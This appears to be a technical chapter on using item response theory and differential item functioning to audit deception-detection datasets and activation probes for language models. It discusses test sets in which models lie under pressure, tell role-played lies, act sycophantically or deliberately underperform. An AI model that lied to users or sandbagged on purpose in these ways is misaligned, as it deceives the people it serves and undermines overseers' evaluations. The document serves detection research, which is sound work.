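The result is the same curve with −a in place of a. If a = 1.5 and b = 0, a probe at θ = 1 used to pass the item 82% of the time and now passes it 18% of the time. A probe at θ = −1 goes from 18% to 82%.

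The six invented probes from the previous section show the same reversal in the item-rest correlation. Probes A, B and C passed item 2, and D, E and F failed it. The last column shows the effect of entering the wrong label for item 2.

| Item | Item-rest correlation, correct labels | Item-rest correlation, item 2 mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | −0.63 |
| 2 | 0.89 | −0.89 |
| 3 | 0.53 | −0.63 |
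| 4 | 0.00 | −0.71 |

Item 2's correlation changes sign, but so do those of items 1 and 3, and item 4's falls from zero to −0.71. With only four items, item 2 makes up a third of the score that each other item is compared with. In a test of several hundred items, one wrong label changes each probe's total by at most one point and barely affects the other correlations.

If an example is so easy that every probe would classify it correctly, a wrong label makes every probe fail it. The results then have no variation to correlate with anything, so the warning sign is a very low pass rate. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, tested 114 language models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. They read the 27 items that every model except six reward models (models trained to score replies) failed. They judged the label wrong in 22 and a matter of taste in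 the other five.

When a model allows only positive discriminations, mislabelled questions can look difficult, and the effect can be large. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) matched 5,984 multiple-choice questions to an earlier re-annotation, which had marked 374 of them as faulty. The faulty questions had an average difficulty of 1.86, compared with −0.10 for the rest. Keeping only the hardest examples to make a test more demanding may therefore increase the proportion of faulty ones.

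### Flipping labels on purpose

The β³-IRT experiment on handwritten 3s and 5s also directly tested negative discrimination. Chen and colleagues flipped 20% of the 1,000 test labels at random, and three of their 12 classifiers gave the same answer for every input. The team repeated the test on two artificial datasets, each with 400 training and 400 test examples.

Most of the items with negative discrimination had flipped labels. When all the digit labels were correct, the model gave no item a negative discrimination. Allowing negative values also showed that many apparently difficult items were easy but mislabelled.

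The classifiers' estimated abilities stayed nearly constant until half of the test labels were wrong. Random label errors do little damage to a ranking. If a share f of the labels is flipped at random, a classifier with true accuracy p scores p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f. With f = 0.2, classifiers with true accuracies of 90% and 70% score 74% and 62%. The gap shrinks, but the better classifier stays ahead until f reaches 0.5, when both score 50%.

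Chen and colleagues warn that this only works if the classifiers' own training data contains very few wrong labels, because errors there distort every classifier's ability and make errors in the test set hard to identify. They suggest starting with a small clean training set and adding items as they pass the analysis.

This condition is hard to meet for deception data, because builders usually label the training and test examples by the same rule. Hopkins and colleagues' rule, for instance, counted every change towards a user's opinion as sycophancy. Probes trained on such labels may learn the rule, mistakes included. The best probes would then agree with the wrong test labels, so those examples would have positive discrimination. Randomly flipped labels are much easier to detect. A few hundred carefully checked training examples might be enough to keep probes from learning the rule's mistakes,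 because the probes only have to be good enough to disagree with a wrong label.

### Finding faulty benchmark questions

Real errors are a harder test than flipped labels. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) looked for them in nine benchmarks, using the answers of 40 to 91 language models. They started from the common practice of summarising a model by its total score. If the total captures everything relevant about ability, the 1PL holds and every item becomes easier as ability rises. Models that pass one item should then be more likely to pass any other.

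They calculated three signals, none of which should be negative under this assumption:

- an item's average tetrachoric correlation with the other items, which estimates how closely the continuous traits behind two right-or-wrong answers are related
- its scalability coefficient, which compares its shared variation with the other items to what chance would produce
- its correlation with the total score.

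In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, human reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid. All three signals found these questions faster than two simpler measures of disagreement between models, but no single signal found them all.

The researchers then used the tetrachoric correlation to pick 50 suspicious questions from each benchmark for review. The reviewers included two licensed medical professionals, a native Thai speaker and a psychologist who specialises in mathematics assessment. On the benchmark where this method worked best, 42 of the 50 flagged questions (84%) were faulty. The GSM8K reviewer also found 16 invalid questions that the earlier review had missed. Many of the faults were in the automatic marking, which accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

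Faults like these can change how models rank. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before an earlier group revised the benchmark, and second from the top afterwards.

*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) compares many such statistics on three of these benchmarks. It introduces the signed isotonic R², which measures how much of the variation in one item a non-decreasing function of another item can explain. The value is negative when the two items move in opposite directions, and an item's score is its average value over all the other items. For right-or-wrong answers, the signed isotonic R² is close to the squared correlation between the two items with the correlation's sign kept.

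The table gives each statistic's AUROC for ranking faulty items as more suspicious than sound ones.

| Statistic | High-school maths | GSM8K | MMLU, five subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed isotonic R² | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.861 |
| Average correlation with other items | 0.889 | 0.872 | 0.865 |
| Item-rest correlation | 0.789 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| 2PL discrimination | 0.711 | 0.873 | 0.837 |
| 2PL difficulty | 0.670 | 0.746 | 0.761 |

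The new statistic is clearly better than the item-rest correlation only on high-school mathematics, and the ordinary average correlation performs almost as well as the new statistic everywhere. The 2PL discrimination is never meaningfully better than these simpler measures. An analyst with a few dozen probes therefore loses little by not fitting a 2PL for this purpose.

These figures may overstate how well correlation-based statistics in general detect faulty questions. Some of the "faulty" labels come from Truong and colleagues' review, which concentrated on questions that a correlation had already flagged, so a faulty question that correlations miss could easily be counted as sound.

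Land and Bikel developed a more specialised signal by fitting each item's curve twice, once assuming that the strongest possible model always agrees with the label and once assuming that it never does, and comparing how well the two curves fit. Of the 200 items where the "never" curve had the largest advantage in fit, 95% had a wrong label, compared with 88% for a version of the item-rest correlation and 72.5% for low 2PL discrimination. GPT-5.4 judged which labels were wrong, so these percentages depend on its accuracy.

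The method missed some faulty items, although precision was high at the top of its list. Of the 874 items that favoured "never", 81% were mislabelled or subjective, but so were 3% of the unflagged items, or roughly 550 out of about 18,000.

Precision among the top 100 items also fell with fewer models, from 98% with all 114 to 90% with 29 and 71% with seven. The smaller panels still covered the full range of ability and excluded near-duplicates, which a set of probes often would not do. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. None of these studies used probes as respondents, but for probes the closest equivalent of ten organisations is probably ten separately built training sets.

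### Four reasons for a flag

**A wrong label** is the simplest explanation. Strong probes predict a different label with high confidence, and a person who reads the example without seeing its label usually chooses the same label as the probes.

**Ambiguous wording** often produces a correlation near zero, because strong probes split between two defensible answers, but it can also produce a negative one. In one GSM8K problem, a carriage costs $15 for the first paid hour and "each hour after that is twice the cost". The answer key lists $75 for three paid hours, but most models, including the strongest, kept doubling the price and answered $105. In a safety benchmark studied by Truong and colleagues, one prompt asked for a story built on a stereotype and used "bird" as slang for a woman. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds scored better. In a deception dataset, a reply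 that is literally true but misleading could cause a similar problem, and flipping its label would only replace one questionable answer with another.

A good example can look faulty if it measures a second trait. Suppose a dataset contains mostly instruction pairs and a few role-playing lies. Probes trained on instruction pairs will have the highest total scores, and if they do badly on role-playing, the role-playing examples will correlate negatively with the total score. Truong and colleagues show that this can happen whenever items depend on sufficiently different abilities. Hardy and colleagues recommend calculating the statistics separately within each topic or subscale.

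The choice of respondents matters for the same reason. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) flagged questions that stronger models were no more likely to answer correctly. They flagged 3.8% of GSM8K when they tested six Qwen2.5 models and 28.1% when they tested six models from several families. The questions and answer key were the same, so most of the additional flags probably reflect differences between the models.

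When there are few independent probes, many valid examples have a negative item-rest correlation by chance. Suppose 371 examples have a difficulty of 0 and a true discrimination of 1, and the labels of seven are flipped. With 40 independent probes, about eight examples should have a negative correlation, including all seven mislabelled ones. With only nine, about 57 should, and only six of those would be mislabelled. Valid examples with low discrimination are more likely to have a negative correlation by chance. If the true discrimination is 0.3, this happens about 18% of the time even with 40 probes.

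Refitting the item response model with new probes helps to rule out chance, and recalculating discrimination within each kind of example helps to detect a second trait. Neither check can distinguish a wrong label from an ambiguous one, which requires reading the example. They also cannot identify valid examples that look faulty because most of the probes share a confound.

### Working with judges and human readers

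Judge models and human reviewers check an example's content, while item statistics are calculated only from probes' responses to it, so the two methods should miss different errors.

| Method | What it finds best | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item statistics | Labels that the better probes contradict, whatever the reason | Errors that the probes learned in training | Many probes that really differ |
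| Judge model | Labels that the transcript contradicts | Errors that the judge shares, and beliefs the transcript doesn't show | At least one reading of every example |
| Human reader | Ambiguity and flaws in the labelling rule | Beliefs the transcript doesn't show | Hours of skilled work |
| Check of what the model knows | Honest mistakes labelled as lies | Cases where the model is unsure | Extra questions to the model |

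Judging at scale takes a lot of computation. For FIBS, Hollinsworth and colleagues generated 455,899 examples and had four inexpensive models read more than 300,000 of them, keeping an example only if all four agreed with its label. If every judge read every example, this step took over a million judgments, in addition to those from earlier rounds. They estimate informally that it cut the share of wrong labels from about 6% to less than 2%. It also removed a large fraction of the examples, probably including some that were valid but difficult, because all four judges had to agree.

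Item statistics are quick to calculate once the probes exist. Hardy and colleagues calculated most of theirs in 4 to 22 seconds per benchmark. Item statistics can also reveal problems that a content check misses. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) keeps a spam email for testing only if the probed model is at least slightly more likely to call it spam than not. The paper acknowledges that this lets in emails about which the model is highly uncertain. A human reader would find nothing wrong with their labels, but different probes' classifications of these emails would probably differ almost at random, giving correlations near zero.

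The most practical way to combine the statistics with human review is to use them to decide which examples people read first. At its estimated error rate of 0.74%, the finished FIBS dataset should still contain about 1,200 wrong labels. Somebody who read 500 examples at random would find about four. If they read 500 flagged examples instead, and only 30% of those were real errors, they would find 150. A judge model could go through the flagged examples first and write a short justification for the human to check. Truong and colleagues tried this on the first 100 GSM8K questions and found that the judge's verdicts of "invalid" were right 98% of the time. But about 28 of the 30 invalid questions had marking faults, so the result is little evidence of how well a judge would detect wrong answer keys.

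Reviewers should label each example before they see its current label or learn whether it was flagged, since either could influence them. Mixing in some unflagged examples also helps, because the errors found among them give an estimate of how many errors the flagging missed.

Automatically deleting the examples that agree least with the rest makes the remaining ones more consistent, whether or not the deleted ones were faulty. Repeating the process can gradually turn a varied deception test into a test of whichever kind of lie was most common at the start, and the test would seem to be improving because its consistency was rising.

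Deleting flagged questions could also remove some of the hardest valid ones. Land and Bikel's method flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test whose answers experts had checked. On these six, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger ones tended to choose the same plausible wrong answer. A wrong answer key can produce the same response pattern, so Land and Bikel describe their output as "a review queue and not a relabeling".

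Reading the flagged examples can also show why the errors occurred. Land and Bikel traced many of theirs to mechanical labelling rules. In one benchmark, for example, a rule shortened the preferred replies so much that some no longer answered the question. Correcting the rule also fixes the errors that no statistic flagged, whereas deleting the flagged examples removes only a few bad ones. If there are only two labels, a reviewer who confirms an error can correct the label and keep the example.

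## Examples that favour one group of probes over another

A correctly labelled, clearly worded example can still be easier for one kind of probe than for another. Educational testers look for such items by comparing groups of equal ability. When they find many, a common explanation is that the test measures more than one ability. Evidence from probes suggests that deception datasets also measure more than one.

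### Comparing probes of equal ability

Testers took up this problem because of exams that decide who gets a qualification or licence. When men and women, or Black and white candidates, had different average scores, testers had to work out whether the test was unfair and which questions were responsible. Zumbo (2007), in *Three Generations of DIF Analyses*, recounts that testers first called such questions biased and later switched to a more neutral term, differential item functioning (DIF). An item shows DIF when members of one group answer it correctly more often than equally able members of another. To call the item biased, testers must also judge that the difference comes from something irrelevant to the test's purpose.

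*DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992) uses the term "impact" for a plain difference in success between two groups, which is distinct from DIF. Suppose 40 probes learned from instruction pairs and 40 from role-playing. On one item, every strong probe has an 80% chance of success and every weak probe a 40% chance, whatever its training data. If 30 of the instruction-pair probes are strong but only 10 of the role-playing probes are, the first group passes the item 70% of the time and the second 50%. The 20-point gap comes entirely from the mix of strong and weak probes, so the item shows no DIF.

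### One item worked through

The Mantel-Haenszel test is the standard way to remove the effect of ability. The analyst sorts the probes into bands by their score on the whole dataset and compares the groups only within each band. The table shows invented results for one item, with 20 probes from each group in each band.

| Ability band | Instruction pairs: right | Instruction pairs: wrong | Role-playing: right | Role-playing: wrong | Odds ratio |
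|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 | 8 | 6 | 14 | 3.5 |
| High | 18 | 2 | 12 | 8 | 6.0 |

In the low band, the odds of a right answer are 12 to 8 (1.5) for instruction-pair probes and 6 to 14 (0.43) for role-playing probes, which gives an odds ratio of 3.5. An item without DIF would have an odds ratio of about 1 in every band.

The test combines the bands into a common odds ratio, α. For each band, the analyst multiplies the right answers of the first group by the wrong answers of the second and divides by the number of probes in the band. The sum of these figures goes on top, and the same sum with right and wrong exchanged goes underneath:

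α = (12 × 14/40 + 18 × 8/40) / (8 × 6/40 + 2 × 12/40) = 7.8 / 1.8 ≈ 4.3

If a role-playing probe has a 50% chance of getting this item right, an instruction-pair probe of the same ability has about an 81% chance.

Educational testers usually report the result on the delta scale of item difficulty. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, give the conversion as −2.35 times the natural logarithm of α, which here is −2.35 × 1.47, or about −3.4. The minus sign means that the item is harder for the second group, which testers call the focal group, than for the first, the reference group.

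NAEP's *The Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* describes how the US government's national school assessment sorts items into three categories. Category A covers absolute values below 1 and values that do not differ significantly from 0. Category C, strong DIF, requires an absolute value above 1.5 that is also significantly greater than 1. Category B covers everything else. The boundaries of 1 and 1.5 correspond to odds ratios of about 1.5 and 1.9, so an odds ratio of 4.3 is well above both.

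With only 80 probes, though, the item barely qualifies for category C. The standard error is about 1.2 delta units, so the 95% range runs from −5.9 to −1.02, which just excludes −1. The calculation also assumes that all 80 probes are independent. If they were 20 probes, each trained with four random seeds that led to the same errors, the standard error would double and the range would run from −8.3 to +1.4. That range includes zero, so the same table would no longer be good evidence of DIF.

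### When the advantage changes with ability

Bands are crude, because two groups can still differ in ability inside a band. Logistic regression uses each respondent's score directly. For one item, the analyst fits three models in turn, where T is the probe's score on the test and G is 1 for instruction-pair probes and 0 for the others:

log-odds of a right answer = β₀ + β₁T

log-odds of a right answer = β₀ + β₁T + β₂G

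log-odds of a right answer = β₀ + β₁T + β₂G + β₃TG

If the second model fits much better than the first, the item shows uniform DIF, meaning one group has the same advantage at every level of ability. If the third fits much better than the second, the DIF is nonuniform, and the advantage grows, shrinks or reverses as ability rises.

In the worked example, T has two values, low and high. Adding G improves the fit far more than chance would (p ≈ 0.004) and again gives an odds ratio of 4.3. Adding TG hardly improves it (p ≈ 0.62), so the difference between the odds ratios of 3.5 in the low band and 6.0 in the high band could easily be chance.

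The Mantel-Haenszel test can miss nonuniform DIF completely. Suppose the two groups swap results in the high band, so that instruction-pair probes get 12 right and 8 wrong, and role-playing probes get 18 right and 2 wrong. The item now favours one group among weak probes and the other among strong ones. The common odds ratio is exactly 1, because the sums in its numerator and denominator are both 4.8. Logistic regression detects the reversal, with p ≈ 0.003 for the TG term.

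Paek (2009), in *Three Statistical Testing Procedures in Logistic Regression*, compared several versions of this method on simulated exams with 100 to 500 people in each group. Testing separately for one kind of DIF found it slightly more often than a single test for either kind. In the example, too, the combined test gives weaker evidence, with p ≈ 0.013 instead of 0.004. Paek also found that the Wald test did worse than comparing the fit of the regression models. The Wald test relies on the estimate and its standard error, and earlier work had shown that it can lose power when the true difference is very large. A small set of probes could reveal only large differences, so an analyst of probes should compare the fit of the regression models.

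The size of the groups is the main obstacle. Maeda and Lu write that DIF analysis needs at least hundreds of examinees per group for each item. With 40 independent probes in each group, an item that half of them pass needs an odds ratio of about 2.4 to reach significance on its own. With nine in each group, it needs a ratio of about 6. Testing every item in a dataset of 371 would also produce 18 or 19 false alarms at the usual 5% level, so the analyst needs a stricter cut-off. Pooling similar examples, such as those built from one template, and testing each pool as a unit would recover some of the lost precision.

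### Anchor items

Matching works only if the score used for matching is fair. If many items in a dataset favour instruction-pair probes, a role-playing probe has to be better than an instruction-pair probe to reach the same total. Among probes with equal totals, the role-playing probes will then do better on the items that favour neither group, and those items will appear to favour role-playing probes.

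One remedy is to run the test, remove the flagged items from the matching score, recalculate the bands and run the test again. Another is to match only on anchor items, which the analyst assumes are equally hard for equally able probes from every group. For deception probes, plain lies about well-known facts might work as anchors if neither group was trained on similar items. Choosing the anchors by content before looking at the results prevents the analyst from picking the items that give the cleanest result. Repeating the analysis with a second set of anchors shows how much the results depend on the choice of anchors.

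An analyst who fits an item response model to each group separately needs anchor items to compare the curves, because each fit sets its own group's average ability to 0. If role-playing probes are weaker by 0.8 on the common scale, every item will seem 0.8 harder for them. The anchor items show this shift too, so the analyst can subtract it from the other items. Zumbo criticises several studies for comparing difficulties from separate fits without putting them on a common scale. Real differences can remain after the correction. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, the average mathematics question still shifted by 1.14 on the ability scale relative to English.

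DIF analysis cannot detect a bias that affects every item equally, whichever anchors are used, because the bias shifts the ability estimates instead. It also cannot detect a fault that misleads every group of probes equally, because DIF is a difference between groups.

### Which probes to compare

| Groups | What they need in common | What DIF could indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Training source | The same replies and activations from one language model | An example resembles one source, for instance by repeating its wording |
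| Model family | The same texts, run through every model | One model knows the fact, or represents it more clearly |
| Layer | The same replies, with probes that differ only in layer | An example depends on surface features, or on information that only later layers contain |
| Language | Translations of the same examples | A translation error, or a fact that is better known in one language |

Comparing probes grouped by training source is probably the best way to start. All the probes can read the same activations from the same model, so a difference between the groups must come from what the probes learned. Comparisons between model families are harder to interpret because the model, the activations and the probe all change together. Comparing layers requires a different test, because the Mantel-Haenszel test assumes independent groups, and each probe at layer 10 has a counterpart at layer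 20 trained on the same examples.

Poorly set cut-offs can produce DIF in any of these comparisons. If the cut-offs for role-playing probes are too high, every deceptive example will appear to favour instruction-pair probes and every honest example will appear to favour role-playing probes. If the flagged examples split by label in this way, the analyst should correct the cut-offs or switch to matched pairs before reading any examples.

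It also helps to predict the flags in advance. Zumbo describes a strategy proposed by Roussos and Stout, in which researchers use their knowledge of the subject to predict where DIF will appear and for whom, then test those predictions. For instance, an analyst could predict that scenarios whose prompt uses the word "deceptive" will favour instruction-pair probes. Explaining flags afterwards is much less reliable. Zumbo quotes William Angoff, who reported that test developers often could not say why perfectly reasonable items had large DIF.

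### How a second ability produces flags

A test can have strong DIF throughout even if none of its items are faulty. Suppose a deception dataset has 70 false statements of fact and 30 role-playing lies. An instruction-pair probe gets 80% of the factual items and 50% of the role-playing items right, for a total of 71 out of 100. A role-playing probe gets 67% of the factual items and 80% of the role-playing items right, which is also 71 in total.

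The probes have equal totals, so the analyst treats them as equally able. With groups of such probes, the role-playing items have an odds ratio of 4 in favour of role-playing probes (3.3 on the delta scale), and the factual items have an odds ratio of about 2 in the other direction (1.6). With large enough groups, all 100 items would be in or near category C. The flags would disappear if the analyst matched probes only on items of the same type, role-playing or factual, as the one being tested.

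The total is also a poor basis for choosing between these probes, since the winner depends on the mix of items:

| Role-playing items out of 100 | Score of instruction-pair probe | Score of role-playing probe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77 | 68 |
| 30 | 71 | 71 |
| 50 | 65 | 74 |

Nobody has established what mix of lies probes would have to detect in practice, and dataset builders tend to include whatever kinds are easiest to collect. A ranking by total score could therefore depend as much on which lies were easy to collect as on how good the probes are.

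School tests provide evidence that DIF often arises this way. Maeda and Lu trained language models to predict DIF from the text of 42,180 English and mathematics questions, then looked for the words that drove the predictions. Many of the words belonged to minor topics that the tests covered by design. The predictions explained only 4% to 32% of the variation in DIF, depending on the groups compared. But the finding would explain a common complaint about DIF reviews, that experts read the flagged questions and find nothing wrong. Deleting questions flagged because of these minor topics would remove part of what the test is supposed to cover.

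### Refusing harmful requests: one ability or several?

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant audit of this kind. Its respondents were language models, so it offers a method and a warning for probing datasets, but no direct evidence about them. The study tested whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain results on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful behaviour. The results came from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run by Stanford researchers. Three other datasets on the leaderboard seemed to measure the same tendency, but the models passed 92% to 94% of their items, which left too little variation to analyse.

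The HarmBench table had 81 models and 398 items. Two language models had judged each reply, and Stewart and colleagues counted a pass only when both gave it a perfect score. The 199 standard items are direct harmful requests, the 99 contextual items place a harmful request in a longer scenario, and the 100 copyright items are requests to reproduce protected text.

The researchers hid a fifth of the answers and used the rest to fit models with different numbers of abilities. They scored each model's predictions of the hidden answers by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the answer that occurred. A lower log-loss means better predictions. They repeated the procedure for five random splits.

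| Item response model | Abilities per language model | Parameters | Held-out log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1PL | 1 | 479 | 0.330 |
| 2PL | 1 | 877 | 0.470 |
| 3PL | 1 | 1,275 | 0.322 |
| 2PL, every item can depend on both abilities | 2 | 1,754 | 0.287 |
| 2PL, every item can depend on all ten abilities | 10 | 8,770 | 0.284 |
| 2PL, one ability for each type of item | 3 | 1,039 | 0.258 |
| 2PL, one ability for each of seven harm topics | 7 | 1,363 | 0.255 |

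One ability is clearly not enough. The best single-ability model reached 0.322 and the three-ability model 0.258, which correspond to typical probabilities of 0.72 and 0.77 for the answer that occurred. The three-ability model predicted better in all five splits, and the margin was similar when Stewart and colleagues used 1PL models throughout (0.330 against 0.263). The comparison between one and several 2PL abilities (0.470 against about 0.28) exaggerates the difference, because something went wrong with the single-ability 2PL. It predicted worse than the 1PL and, judging by the AIC figures, also fitted its own training answers worse. The 2PL contains the 1PL as a special case, so that should not happen unless the fitting failed or the priors were too tight.

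The three abilities are correlated, most strongly standard and contextual, at 0.785. Copyright had a correlation of 0.451 with standard and 0.603 with contextual. Stewart and colleagues suggest that copyright is less correlated with the other two because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it. When they removed the copyright items, using two abilities instead of one still lowered the log-loss in every split, from an average of 0.293 to 0.278.

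They then tested for DIF between 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, using the Mantel-Haenszel test with three ability bands. They simulated 5,000 tables without DIF, recorded the largest value in each, and set the cut-off at the 95th percentile of those values, so that a table without DIF would have a 5% chance of producing any flag. The test flagged 13 items when models were matched on a single overall score, and one when they were matched on their score for the relevant type of item. Logistic regression flagged 17 and two items, respectively.

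The study also has a good example of impact without DIF. Models available only through their developers' services passed 77.6% of items on average, compared with 50.7% for models with downloadable weights. After matching, no item met the strict cut-off for DIF under any of the scores.

### Why the fall from 13 flags to one settles little

The fall could mean that the flags came from adding different abilities together, as in the invented deception dataset above, but real differences between developers could also produce it. Suppose Anthropic had trained its models especially hard to refuse one type of request. Those models would do better on items of that type, so their estimated ability on that type would rise. Matching on this ability compares them with OpenAI models that refuse equally often, which removes the effect of the special training from the comparison. Stewart and colleagues make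 this point and do not conclude that developers' models behave alike. In the extreme, an analyst who gave every item its own ability could never find any DIF.

The strict cut-off also makes the change look more complete than it is. Stewart and colleagues report how many of the 398 items exceeded a looser cut-off, which 5% of items, or about 20, would exceed by chance. Under the single score, 94 items exceeded it. Under the three narrower scores, 27, 16 and 7 did, or 50 altogether. Narrower matching therefore removed more than half of the excess over chance, but about 30 items' worth remained.

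The groups were also very small, averaging fewer than four Anthropic models per ability band. Models from one developer are not independent, because they share training methods and data. This dependence could create flags unrelated to either developer's approach to safety, or leave real differences undetected.

To separate these explanations, researchers would need an estimate of ability that doesn't come from the items being tested. For probes, they could get one experimentally by training one group with role-playing examples and another without them, keeping everything else the same, and matching the groups on their performance on a separate set of factual lies. Any difference on the role-playing items would then be an effect of the training data. Outside researchers can't vary developers' models this way, but they can train a linear probe quickly.

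### One deception probe or several?

Natarajan and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether probes need more than one ability. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the set of factual statements, the layer and the tokens, and measured how much each choice affected the AUROC. They repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Choice | Share of variance, Gemma 2 9B | Share of variance, Llama 3.3 70B |
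|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The agreement between two quite different models is reassuring, but the shares depend on how varied the options were. The researchers wrote instructions for behaviours as different as forgery and white lies, while the alternative training sets were nearly all short statements of fact. A training set of scenarios or conversations might have made more difference.

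These figures measure each probe's overall performance, so they show differences in ability and provide little evidence about DIF. They can still help in planning an analysis. Probes that differ only in their factual statements will probably be near-copies of each other, so comparing groups based on those statements would be mostly wasted effort. Grouping probes by their instructions makes more sense.

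Comparing probes on different kinds of lies gives evidence for separate abilities. Natarajan and colleagues wrote 16 instruction pairs for different types of deception, using a list from a 1991 book on human performance. With the standard instructions, the average AUROC across ten test sets was 0.689. The best general probe, selected using 50 examples from each of three sets, raised it to 0.721. Using the best type-specific probe for each test set raised it to 0.797.

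The gain over the standard probe varied greatly between test sets. It was 0.001 on a set where the model tries to convince a user of something false, because the standard probe already scored 0.984 there. On a set where the model lies under pressure about facts it knows, a probe trained on instructions about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697, compared with 0.374 for the standard probe. On a set where the model deliberately underperforms, a probe for concealment scored 0.657, compared with 0.518 for the standard probe.

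The gain of 0.108 is an upper limit, as Natarajan and colleagues say. They ran all the type-specific probes on each test set and reported the best score, so some winners were lucky. The underperformance set has 201 examples, which gives each AUROC a standard error of about 0.04. If 16 unrelated probes were equally good, the best would appear about 0.07 better than it really was. The real probes make many of the same errors, so the inflation should be smaller, but it could still account for a noticeable part of the gain.

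They ran two checks on this. In the split-half test, the chosen probe ranked among the top three on the other half in 67% of cases. They also generated new examples of each type of deception, so they knew which probe should do best. The matched probe ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 types, compared with about 3 types expected from random ranking, and it beat the standard probe for 12 of the 16. So matching probes to types of deception does help, though less dependably than one would expect from the 0.108.

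One of the researchers' examples shows what DIF might look like in practice. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. A customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before two fatal crashes, and the model answers truthfully. The standard probe classifies the reply as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions about outright lying classifies it as honest. The researchers suspect that the standard probe reacts to the conflict between the truthful reply and the role, which called for a lie. If so, other truthful replies that go against a role should also favour the second kind of probe, and an analyst could test that prediction on examples nobody has looked at yet.

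### Whether deception should be one scale

Some evidence supports a single scale. When Natarajan and colleagues compared probes' scores across all the test examples, the probes for six of the 16 types (evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick and white lie) had correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 with one another. Probes trained on harmless behaviours, such as joking or admitting ignorance, formed a separate group. Many different probes also did well on the new examples of evasion, hoaxes and forgery. These results suggest that the probes share some signal. However, the researchers pooled the test sets before calculating the correlations, so the correlations could partly reflect common reactions to the sets' topic or style.

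The standard probe is very good on one test set but worse than chance on another, where other probes do better, so its results are hard to fit on one scale. If a dataset combined the two sets, valid examples of the rarer kind of lie could have negative discrimination and look mislabelled.

A few named scales are probably better than either one or 16. Of the other ten types in Natarajan and colleagues' list, six formed one loose group, three formed another, and counterfeit evidence resembled none of the others. Someone would need to repeat the analysis on other models before treating these groups as the right ones. *Role-playing*, *instructed lies* and *deliberate underperformance* would be a reasonable starting division because builders already collect them separately.

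Named scales add few parameters. In the HarmBench study, going from one ability to three named ones added 162 parameters, two for each language model, because each item still depended on only one ability. Letting every item depend on two unnamed abilities added 877. With 40 probes and 371 items, three named abilities would need only 80 more parameters than one. The analyst should also estimate the correlations between the scales, and it makes sense to merge any two with a correlation near 1. To check whether the extra scales help, the analyst can again hold out all the probes from one training source, giving the fitted model only some of their answers. Stewart and colleagues hid answers at random, which is an easier test.

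In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), researchers tested the division between kinds of deception directly. They trained some probes on lies that models told under instruction and others on lies that models told without it, then tested each group on the other kind of lie. They also examined fabrication and omission separately. This design would be ideal for a DIF analysis given results for individual examples, because the groups of probes match the kinds of item exactly.

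The number of abilities among probes is separate from the number of directions a model uses to represent deception. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) investigates the number of directions by comparing ordinary linear probes with more complex ones, including a probe that uses one direction for truth and another for whether a statement is affirmative or negated. Even if a model represented all deception along one direction, probes would have several abilities if their training sets taught them different shortcuts. If a model used five directions but every probe learned from the same mixture of lies, the probes might differ only in overall quality. DIF analysis can show that probes disagree systematically, but researchers have to examine the activations to find out why.

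### Mapping probes and items

DIF tests require the analyst to name the groups first, and named scales require a division of the items. A latent space item response model (LSIRM) needs neither. Jeon, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Mapping unobserved item-respondent interactions*, developed it for cases where equally able people have different chances on equally difficult items. It is the map-based model mentioned earlier, in which the chance of success falls as the distance between respondent and item grows:

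log-odds of a right answer = θ + β − distance

Here β is the item's easiness. Suppose two probes both have θ = 1 and an item has β = 0.5. A probe at distance 0.5 from the item has log-odds of 1, or a 73% chance, of getting it right. A probe at distance 2.5 has log-odds of −1, or 27%. The same probes do unexpectedly well on items that are close together, so the analyst can read those items and look for a common feature.

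The largest application to language models shows that such a map can be useful but is easy to misread. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* covers 1,348 models and 5,761 questions from a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Questions from the same task often formed separate clusters on the map depending on whether the correct answer was "Yes" or "No". In a task about who is telling the truth, one model got all 122 "Yes" questions right and all 128 "No" questions wrong, and another did the reverse. The two models have about the same accuracy and hardly any skill at the task. A map of probes would probably separate deceptive from honest examples in the same way whenever the probes' cut-offs differed.

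The researchers then added a term for each model's tendency to do better on items with particular answers. With this term, "Yes" and "No" questions were much less separated on the map. Excluding the estimated contribution of these tendencies also changed the rankings greatly, and two models whose totals differed by only 14 questions ended up 717 places apart. After a similar correction, made separately for each task, the distances still reduced the log-loss on hidden answers from 0.354 to 0.332 in a separate sample of 100 models.

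The correction did not necessarily produce a better ranking. In another experiment, researchers ranked 17 models by their choices between labelled options and compared this ranking with one based on the full text of the options. The correlation between the two rankings fell from 0.98 to 0.88 after they adjusted for label preferences. Changing how the answers are scored, for example by using matched pairs for probes, is therefore safer than removing a preference statistically afterwards.

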